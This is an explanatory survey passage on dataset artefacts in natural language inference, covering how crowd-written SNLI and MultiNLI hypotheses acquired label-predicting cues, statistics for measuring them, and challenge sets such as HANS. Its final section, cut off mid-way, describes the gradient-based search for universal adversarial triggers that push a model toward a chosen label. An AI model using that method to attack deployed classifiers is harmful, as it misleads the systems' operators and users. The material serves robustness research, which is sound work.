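# Overfitting to dataset artefacts as a cause of brittleness in NLP models

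## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

In natural language processing (NLP), a dataset artefact is a cue that predicts the right answer in one dataset because of how people made that dataset rather than because of the task itself. Many papers call it a "bias" or a "spurious correlation". A model that learns such cues can score well on a benchmark and still be brittle, meaning that its accuracy drops sharply when someone makes small edits to the inputs or takes them from another source. Much of the research on whether artefacts cause brittleness uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another.

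An NLI model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of the premise "A boy in a large pool" with the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool", which is a contradiction. If an editor changes the premise to "A large, empty pool", the correct label becomes entailment. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word "nobody" appears gets the original pair right and the edited pair wrong. That rule would work very well on the best-known NLI dataset, where all 1,784 training hypotheses containing "nobody is" are labelled contradiction.

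### How crowd workers wrote the data

That dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it because earlier collections were too small to train neural networks. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one alternative that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

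The original captions became the premises and the workers' sentences became the hypotheses. The labels depend on reading both sentences as descriptions of the same scene. Otherwise, "Nobody is in a pool" might refer to a different pool, and the pair would be neutral.

The labels are mostly reliable. Four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. The bias comes from the sentences workers chose to write. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers used shortcuts, such as negating something to produce a contradiction, and that the worked example primed them. "Animal" and "outdoors" did become typical words of entailed hypotheses. These choices skew the sample heavily towards certain kinds of entailment and contradiction, even though they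 don't make any single pair wrong.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept SNLI's writing task but changed the source material. The premises of their corpus, MultiNLI, come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for its 433,000 pairs. Only five genres appear in the training set. A "matched" test set covers those five and a "mismatched" one covers the rest. ESIM, a strong neural model of the time, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. The hypotheses in both sets came from the same kind of writing task, so both can contain habits that the task encouraged, and the similar scores may reflect those habits rather than robustness to new material. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both SNLI and MultiNLI to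 evaluate large language models.

### Standard training and two kinds of overfitting

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, adjusts a model's parameters *w* to make the average loss over *n* training examples as small as possible. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat{p}(y\mid x_i;w),\,y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

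Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model assigns to each label for input $x_i$. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label $y_i$, and the last term penalizes large parameters. Every example has the same weight, 1/*n*, and the formula does not measure how the model arrives at its answer.

A small calculation shows why this favours artefacts. Suppose 1,000 training pairs have hypotheses containing a certain word, and 950 of the pairs are contradictions and 50 are entailments. A model that gives the three labels equal probability has an average loss of 1.10 on these pairs. A model that ignores the premise and always gives contradiction 95% and entailment 5% has an average loss of 0.20. Relying on the word alone removes about four-fifths of the loss. Three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 counterexamples, the pairs for which the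 word predicts the wrong label.

People often describe a model like this as overfitted, but in textbook overfitting a model fits accidents of individual training examples and so scores worse on data held out from training. Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier on words and word pairs that scored 99.7% on the SNLI training set and 78.2% on the test set. When they trained a neural network only on SICK, an NLI dataset with 4,500 training examples, it scored 100% in training and 71.3% in testing. Learning an artefact produces no such gap, because a test set is usually a random share of the same collection, and the cue predicts the labels about as well there as in the training set. SNLI keeps each caption within a single part of the data, but the workers' writing habits can still appear in every part.

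Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, draw the same distinction between "overfitting features", which fail on a random test set, and "shortcut features", which work on that test set but fail on data from a different distribution. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned position rather than shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the layout changed.

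The two faults can also reinforce each other. Bayat and colleagues built an artificial task in which each input has a feature that truly determines the label, a stronger cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing, and random noise unique to that input. Without the noise, the model learned the cue first, but the counterexamples, where the cue disagreed with the label, kept the loss high until the model shifted to the true feature and generalised well. With the noise, the model memorised the counterexamples one by one. The training loss reached zero, which left no training signal for learning the true feature, and the model failed on new counterexamples. Their proof covers a linear model with a single true feature, a much simpler setting than language. The work still shows that a model can generalise well despite an artefact in its data, and that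 whether it does can depend on memorisation.

### One explanation, three claims

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, ask whether models have "learned to solve a dataset rather than the underlying task". Explaining brittleness this way involves three claims: that the dataset contains an artefact, that the trained model uses it, and that this use causes the failures on edited inputs. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a given model may not use an artefact that exists, and a model that does use one may fail for some other reason.

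Counting words and labels can show a correlation, but calling it an artefact takes a judgement about the task, and researchers disagree about how to make that judgement. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several competing definitions of "spurious correlation" in NLP. The strictest comes from *Competency Problems* (2021), which argues that in language understanding no single feature should carry any information about the label on its own. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard would make almost every correlation spurious. In food reviews, "pizza" may go with praise because reviewers like pizza, while "amazing" goes with praise because of what it means. Replacing "pizza" with another noun usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to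 break when the reviewers change. Eisenstein seems right to conclude that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task.

"Nobody" is a harder case than "pizza" because even a perfect model has to use it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes between necessary and sufficient features. A feature is necessary for a label to the extent that changing the feature would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. Negation words in NLI are often necessary but rarely sufficient, so the fault is relying on them alone. Deleting "nobody" is a poor test for this fault because the answer ought to change. A better test keeps the word and changes its surroundings, as the empty pool example does.

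A dataset can contain an artefact that a model trained on it doesn't use. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on full SNLI pairs and separately on the hypotheses alone. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, where guessing would score about a third. The 61.6% shows that many of the labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Román Jaimes considers performance up to that level probably due to artefacts, but the full model may have got many of the same pairs right by using the premise.

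The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Román Jaimes took 468 validation pairs containing strongly predictive phrases and used language models to edit each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. ELECTRA-Small labelled 81.6% of the original and edited examples correctly, but it got both the original and its edited version right only 63.5% of the time. It therefore got exactly one of the two right about 36% of the time and almost never got both wrong. A model that keeps its answer when the premise changes would produce this pattern. It might do so because it relies on the hypothesis, or because it is not sensitive enough to small changes in the premise.

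Some failures have nothing to do with artefacts. All the neural models that Bowman and colleagues tested predicted that "A man bit a dog" follows from a caption about a dog biting a man. One of those models adds up the vectors for the words in each sentence, so it cannot represent who bit whom and would make the same kind of mistake however carefully someone had built the dataset. Edited test sets can also introduce grammar that was rare in a model's training data, in which case the unfamiliar sentences account for part of the lost accuracy. Finding a cue does not prove that it affects a model's predictions, so *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses a language model to generate candidate shortcuts and then tests their causal effect in a separate stage.

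### Which edits should cause failure

A perturbation is a small edit to an input that either keeps the correct label or changes it in a known way. Typos, paraphrases and irrelevant additions should keep the label. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model "fickle" when its answer changes but the correct label does not, and "obstinate" when the correct label changes but its answer does not. In one of their MultiNLI examples, the premise "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts" entails a hypothesis beginning "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT, a language model from 2018, changed its answer from entailment to neutral when two supposed synonym swaps were made together, "employer" for "employers" in the premise and "incessant" for "continued" in the hypothesis. When "employee" replaced "employers" in the original hypothesis,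 BERT still answered entailment, with 99.5% confidence.

Fixing one fault can worsen the other. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps, the share that fooled it fell from 36% to 11%, but the share of antonym swaps that did so rose from 56% to 63%. The edits are also unreliable. "Incessant" makes the hypothesis ungrammatical, and in their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) warn that many edits meant to preserve the label do not.

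The artefact explanation covers some failures of both kinds. The table shows how it applies to a model that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction.

| Edit | Premise / hypothesis | Correct label | What happens to the cue | Failure predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the premise | A large, empty pool / Nobody is in a pool | Entailment | Stays, and now misleads | Yes |
| Paraphrase the hypothesis | A boy in a large pool / The pool is deserted | Contradiction | Disappears | More likely than before |
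| Add an irrelevant phrase | A boy in a large pool / No doubt a boy is in a pool | Entailment | Appears, and misleads | Yes |
| Misspell another word | A boy in a lrage pool / Nobody is in a pool | Contradiction | Stays, and still helps | No |

If the hypothesis is right, models should fail wherever an edit breaks the agreement between cue and label, whether or not the edit changes the label. If accuracy also collapses after typos that leave every cue in place, the collapse has another cause. An early result from Le Bras and colleagues fits this distinction. They removed the most predictable examples from SNLI, and training on the rest improved performance on HANS, a test set aimed at word-overlap cues, but made no real difference on noisy inputs (79.5% against 79.8%).

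Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the training sum. Filtering removes the examples that an artefact makes easy to predict. Reweighting keeps every example but replaces the equal weights of 1/*n*, usually to give counterexamples more weight. Augmentation adds new examples, such as the empty pool with its "nobody" hypothesis. The choice matters a great deal for some cues. SNLI's training set has no pair in which "nobody is" goes with entailment or neutral. Reweighting can therefore reduce the influence of the 1,784 contradictions with that phrase, but it has no counterexamples to upweight, whereas augmentation can add some.

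## Statistics of the datasets: which artefacts exist

The phrase "nobody is" appears in only about 0.3% of SNLI's training pairs, so it cannot matter much by itself. To estimate how much all such cues predict together, researchers train a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each input. In NLI this is usually a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. The same hypothesis can be true of one scene and false of another, so a score well above chance suggests that the hypothesis's wording predicts the label.

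### Predicting labels without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for a majority baseline that always gives the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, whose genres were absent from training. The majority baselines were 35.4% and 35.2%. The cues worked almost as well on the mismatched set, which suggests that they come more from the writing task than from the source texts.

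Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with InferSent, a neural model that reads the words in order. SNLI and MultiNLI were the only ones in which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest. The figures are test accuracy, except for MultiNLI, where they are accuracy on the matched development set.

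| Dataset | Pairs | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 3,400 | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.27% | 85.27% |
| SICK | 10,000 | Existing sentences edited by rule | 56.87% | 56.87% |
| MPE | 10,000 | Simplified photo captions | 42.40% | 42.40% |
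| SciTail | 25,000 | Science questions turned into statements | 66.56% | 60.04% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Sentences generated by a program | 62.61% | 57.26% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Premises with a word replaced by a supposed paraphrase | 61.11% | 57.48% |
| SPR | 150,000 | Templates about the people and things in a premise | 86.57% | 65.44% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Crowd workers | 55.52% | 35.45% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | Crowd workers | 69.00% | 34.28% |

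The model beat the majority baseline on six datasets and gave every example the most common label on the other four. Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by method of construction, although the gains relative to the baseline were largest where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Dataset size may partly explain the results, since the four datasets with no gain are also the smallest. A model may need more than 10,000 examples to learn a weak cue. For example, InferSent gained nothing on SICK, even though Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation highly predictive of its labels.

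A high score does not always come from artefacts. On SPR, a model given only the hypotheses beat the best published result for models given both sentences, which was 80.6%. SPR's hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and the model classified both correctly. Knowing what the words mean is enough to judge them without a premise. In FN+, however, the cue was an artefact of how the dataset was built, because bad paraphrases often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked four samples of 50 hypotheses by hand. In the two samples of entailed hypotheses, 88% and 68% were grammatical, against 38% and 20% in the two samples of non-entailed hypotheses.

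In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to separate world knowledge from artefacts in FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. BERT scored 61.7% from the claims alone, against a majority baseline of 33.3%. They then trained InferSent on the claims with two sets of word vectors. It scored 57.3% with vectors learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random vectors, which carry no knowledge of the world. Most of InferSent's advantage over the baseline therefore came from patterns in FEVER's claims.

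### How writing habits became cues

Workers had to write three sentences for every SNLI caption, and Gururangan and colleagues trace the dataset's cues to a few shortcuts they took. The easiest way to write an entailed sentence is to make the caption vaguer. "Dog" becomes "animal", "guitar" becomes "instrument", an exact number becomes "at least", and "man" or "woman" becomes "person".

To write a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a plausible detail that the caption leaves open. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does it "to help provide for her family". As a result, purposes, causes and descriptive words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" came to indicate the neutral label. The worked example in the instructions also includes a purpose, with puppies running "to catch a stick". Román Jaimes found that "tall human" occurs 587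 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, almost always with the neutral label. The phrase reflects two of the workers' habits, generalising ("human") and adding an unsupported detail ("tall").

To write contradictions, workers either negated something or named an incompatible activity. Poliak and colleagues point out that photo captions usually describe people doing things, so saying that the person is asleep contradicts nearly all of them. Of the ten most frequent words they list as strong signs of contradiction, three refer to sleeping and four express negation or absence ("nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty"). "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

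Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Even the most revealing words are fairly rare, and the 67% accuracy comes from many small cues combined.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

The simplest measure of a cue is the share of hypotheses containing a word *w* that have the label *l*, written $p(l\mid w)$. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares that share with how common the label is overall:

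$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word that appears with only one label has the maximum PMI with that label, ln 3 (about 1.10), even if the word occurs only once. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each raw count. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI falls almost to zero.

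Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which multiplies the same logarithm by how often the word and label occur together:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

In FEVER, the word pairs with the highest local mutual information (LMI) for refuted claims include "did not", "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to". Of the claims containing "did not", 83% are labelled refuted in the training set and 90% in the development set, so learning this cue does not lower a model's score on the development set.

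LMI can give frequency too much weight. When Román Jaimes ranked SNLI's word pairs for contradiction, "in the" came first. It goes with contradiction only 42% of the time, but it occurs 33,127 times. With raw counts in place of probabilities, its score is roughly 13,900 × 0.23, or 3,200, while "nobody is" gets 1,784 × 1.10, or about 1,960. Román Jaimes therefore replaced the frequency with its logarithm:

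$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,l)=\log\big(\mathrm{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

For "nobody is" this gives ln 1,784 × ln 3 = 7.49 × 1.10, or about 8.2 (the published table has 8.26). The score for "in the" drops to about 2.2. The new ranking puts "nobody is" first and has five negation phrases in the top fifteen, compared with one under ordinary LMI. It was designed to find strong cues to edit, and it suits that purpose. But none of these measures sets a threshold for when a correlation counts as an artefact.

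### Should any single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues offer a statistical answer. They start from their assumption that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, and they model human bias as a process of rejection. An imaginary writer draws an example from an unbiased pool. If a certain word appears in it with the label the writer doesn't associate with that word, the writer throws the example back with probability *r* and draws again. With two equally common labels, every example that pairs the word with its favoured label survives, but only a share 1 − *r* of the others does. The favoured label's share among examples with the word is then

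$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is one half with no rejection and 1 when rejection is certain. It does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data from the same writers does not change the bias. Gardner and colleagues offer this as a rough description of how people's biases affect a dataset, not as a theory of how people think.

To detect the bias, they compare the observed share $\hat p$ for a word with *n* occurrences with the share $p_0$ expected without bias, which is one third in SNLI:

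$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Testing 28,000 words at the usual threshold would produce many false positives, so the analysis uses a much stricter one, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, and a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches it at 36%.

Larger datasets show more artefacts because the test can detect smaller biases when words occur more often. Suppose a word goes with the neutral label 36% of the time, regardless of dataset size. The difference from chance is not significant at 1,000 occurrences, but it is at 10,000. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the significance threshold. The bias in each word is no larger in the full dataset, but there is more evidence of it, which a model may also be able to learn from during training.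 The words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose. Such words are very common but only weakly linked to the label, so a ranking by PMI would put them far down the list.

Employing more writers helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out. SNLI's workers all read the same instructions.

The assumption behind this test is its weak point. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, adopt it only for NLI and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. Among SNLI training pairs with "nobody" in either sentence, they count 2,368 contradictions and 13 non-contradictions, and few people would defend that ratio as a fact about English. The assumption is less clearly justified for other tasks. Gardner and colleagues also applied their test to deciding whether a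 phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The combination of "have" and "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, but they grant that this is not an artefact, because English grammar leaves hardly any choice.

Eisenstein argues that such correlations are nearly unavoidable and shows why with a toy grammar for reviews. Each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("was" or "was not") and an adjective phrase ("delicious"). If 10% of the sentences are negated, in favourable and unfavourable reviews alike, favourable adjectives appear in 90% of the favourable reviews and 10% of the others. "Delicious" then predicts praise even though the data were collected without error. To remove this correlation, reviewers would have to write "was not disappointing" as often as "was delicious". They would also have to praise and criticise each dish equally often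 to stop the subject from predicting whether a review is favourable. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, and real text is very unlikely to meet them all.

Conversely, a word's lack of correlation with the label does not prove that a model can safely ignore it. If exactly half the sentences with each label contain a negation, "not" does not predict the label by itself, yet removing it from a sentence still reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concedes that the alternative criterion, whether changing a word would change the label, does not single out negation either, since changing "was" to "was not" affects the label just as changing the adjective does.

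For sentiment, therefore, a significance test cannot replace knowledge of the task, but it is more useful for NLI. Whether a hypothesis is entailed or contradicted usually depends on its premise, so a strong correlation between one of its words and the label most likely reflects how people chose and paired the sentences. Even in NLI, the example of the sentient experts in SPR is a reason to look at the words before calling them artefacts.

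### Datasets written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether having a language model write the hypotheses avoids the artefacts attributed to crowd workers' shortcuts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, including the same example about dogs, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone.

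| Author of the hypotheses | BERT, hypothesis only | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's data had the most reliable labels but also the strongest artefacts. Checking labels one at a time would not have revealed these artefacts, because most examples were labelled correctly. For example, "swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about hikers, but GPT-4 used the phrase in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions.

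The models' hypotheses also contained cues similar to those in the workers'. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI's own, although corresponding hypotheses in the two sets shared few words. GPT-4 apparently produced the same kinds of cue more regularly than people did. In an extended version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak found that a simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% on each model's data but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

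The procedure may be part of the cause. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, whereas each model received one caption at a time, without its earlier answers. Some of the most revealing words, such as "there", "catch" and "couch", also appear in the prompt's example. Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt and did not filter the output, so their figures apply to careless generation with models that are now old. The figures still show that artefacts are not unique to human writers.

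### Artefacts that a partial-input baseline misses

Dataset builders still use the hypothesis-only check as evidence of quality. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 77% to 88% when given both sentences and only 21% to 29% when given the hypothesis alone. It concludes that the data are robust against simple annotation artefacts. However, the check is weak when it uses a ready-made model that has not been trained on the dataset's hypotheses, because such a model has had no chance to learn their artefacts.

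Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that even a properly trained partial-input baseline can perform poorly on a dataset full of artefacts. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that each pair of code words determined the label. For example, A in the premise meant entailment when paired with B in the hypothesis, contradiction when paired with F and neutral when paired with D. No code word predicts the label alone, so neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model can use them, but a model that sees both sentences can predict every label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

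They found a milder version of this in the original SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun thus removed about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one test example, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". People in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, and similar training pairs were contradictions, although a camera doesn't rule out crying.

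Word overlap is another cue that a model can detect only by comparing both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones, probably because some workers just deleted words from the caption. A hypothesis that adds no new words is therefore entailed about 96% of the time. A hypothesis-only model cannot use this cue, so its score can miss much of what a full model might exploit.

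The score may also exaggerate the harm, because a full model need not rely on the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak cite Srikanth and Rudinger's finding that full NLI models do use the premise, and say it is unclear how much the artefacts in their own study reduce robustness. Statistics can also understate the harm. Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI so that thousands of words were spread more evenly across the three labels, but models trained on it still showed strong signs of the original word biases. The reweighting had strengthened some correlations between labels and pairs of words, which may have let the models learn the same cues in another way.

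## Tests on trained models: whether they use the artefacts

An artefact usually points to the right label on ordinary test sets, so researchers build challenge sets in which the suspected cue points to the wrong label. A model that relies on the cue should do much worse on such a set, and its wrong answers should be the labels the cue points to.

### HANS and word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It tests whether models use three shortcuts that label a hypothesis as entailed because its words match the premise. For each shortcut, the table shows a pair where it works and a pair where it fails, along with the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

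| Shortcut | It treats a hypothesis as entailed if | Works | Fails | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All its words are in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor / The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctors | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | It is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer / Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced / The lawyer danced | 99% | 4% |
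| Constituent | It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran / The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist / The actor slept | 98% | 16% |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being implausible. They used only verbs that appear in the required grammatical patterns at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" because the line between them is often unclear for these sentences. With two labels, guessing would score 50%.

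The BERT model scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time. It got 39% right on one kind of non-entailed overlap pair, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI and scored 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

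Few training examples in MultiNLI contradict these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can label those pairs correctly with another shortcut, treating a negation in the premise alone as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs as clear evidence against relying on overlap.

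However, the training data alone do not determine whether a model uses the artefacts. RoBERTa (2019) has nearly the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on more text. In *UNMASK*'s experiments, RoBERTa averaged 74.5% on HANS after standard training on MultiNLI, compared with about 52% for BERT.

### Missing examples as a rival explanation

BERT might fail on HANS because it never learned from MultiNLI how word order affects entailment. To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training set. BERT then scored 100% on both entailed and non-entailed pairs for all three shortcuts, so its architecture did not cause the failure. An older model that ignores word order still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

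The added pairs could also teach new shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers left out entailed pairs with passive premises but kept non-entailed ones. BERT had previously labelled the entailed passives correctly, but it then got all of them wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

For word overlap, missing examples and an artefact are largely the same fault, because the shortage of counterexamples makes overlap so predictive. But a model that had only failed to learn about word order might be expected to guess. BERT instead almost always answers "entailment", which is better explained by a cue that pushes it towards that label.

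Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to test whether a model does poorly on a challenge set because of gaps in its training data or because of its own limits. They train the model further on a few examples from the challenge set, then test it again on both the original and the challenge data. If the challenge score rises to match the original score, and the original score doesn't fall, the training data probably lacked something the model could easily learn. If the difference between the scores remains, the cause is probably a limit of the model.

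They applied this to five of the NLI stress tests, which Naik and colleagues made in 2018 by editing existing examples automatically or generating new ones. The results are for ESIM and the model that ignores word order, both trained on MultiNLI.

| Stress test | What it changes | After a small dose of training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
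| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | Most of the gap remains |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Most of the gap remains |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses new pairs about quantities | Gap closes, but accuracy on MultiNLI falls |

On the overlap and negation tests, 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap. The failure on misspelled inputs seems to have a separate cause, since typos usually leave the known cues in place and even a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter did not recover. The length test is less informative because ESIM lost only 2.5 points on it to begin with.

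Closing a gap doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the cue. Every example in the negation test contains the same added phrase, so a model could learn to ignore that phrase and still treat other negations as signs of contradiction. The numerical test has its own artefact, because about 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules can score over 80% on this test, so ESIM's quick recovery on it is poor evidence that the model learned arithmetic.

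Research on robustness commonly uses two other kinds of test. For Adversarial NLI, published in 2020, Nie and colleagues had people write hypotheses designed to fool the models of the time, over three rounds. A low score on it shows that a model is weak but not why, because an example could be included whatever the reason a model got it wrong. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues introduced contrast sets the same year. A contrast set groups a test example with slightly edited versions of it, usually with different correct labels, and shows whether a model changes its answer when it should.

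### Differences between random seeds

Chance also affects how well a model does on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

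On HANS, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, but it varied much less in the other five main categories. On subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, so BERT's score of zero on swaps in the original HANS experiment was partly due to chance.

An artefact in the data therefore cannot fully explain how a particular model behaves, since the same data produced models that relied on overlap to very different degrees. Chance cannot fully explain it either, because even the best of the 100 models barely beat guessing on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and the models differed mostly in how far below guessing they scored. The data seem to push every model towards the shortcut, and chance affects how much each model relies on it.

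According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the better and worse of these models lie in separate "basins" of the loss. Gradually changing one model's parameters into those of a model in the other basin raises the loss along the way. Both basins fit MultiNLI about equally well, so standard training does little to favour the one that generalises better. If a comparison uses only one training run per method, a lucky seed can easily look like an improvement.

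### Words that trigger an answer

Instead of starting from a suspected artefact, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for any word that would push a model towards a chosen label when placed in front of every hypothesis. They began with "the" and calculated how the loss for the chosen label would change if that word's vector *e* changed slightly. They then looked for the vocabulary word whose vector *e′* should reduce the loss most:

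$$\arg\min_{e'}\;(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

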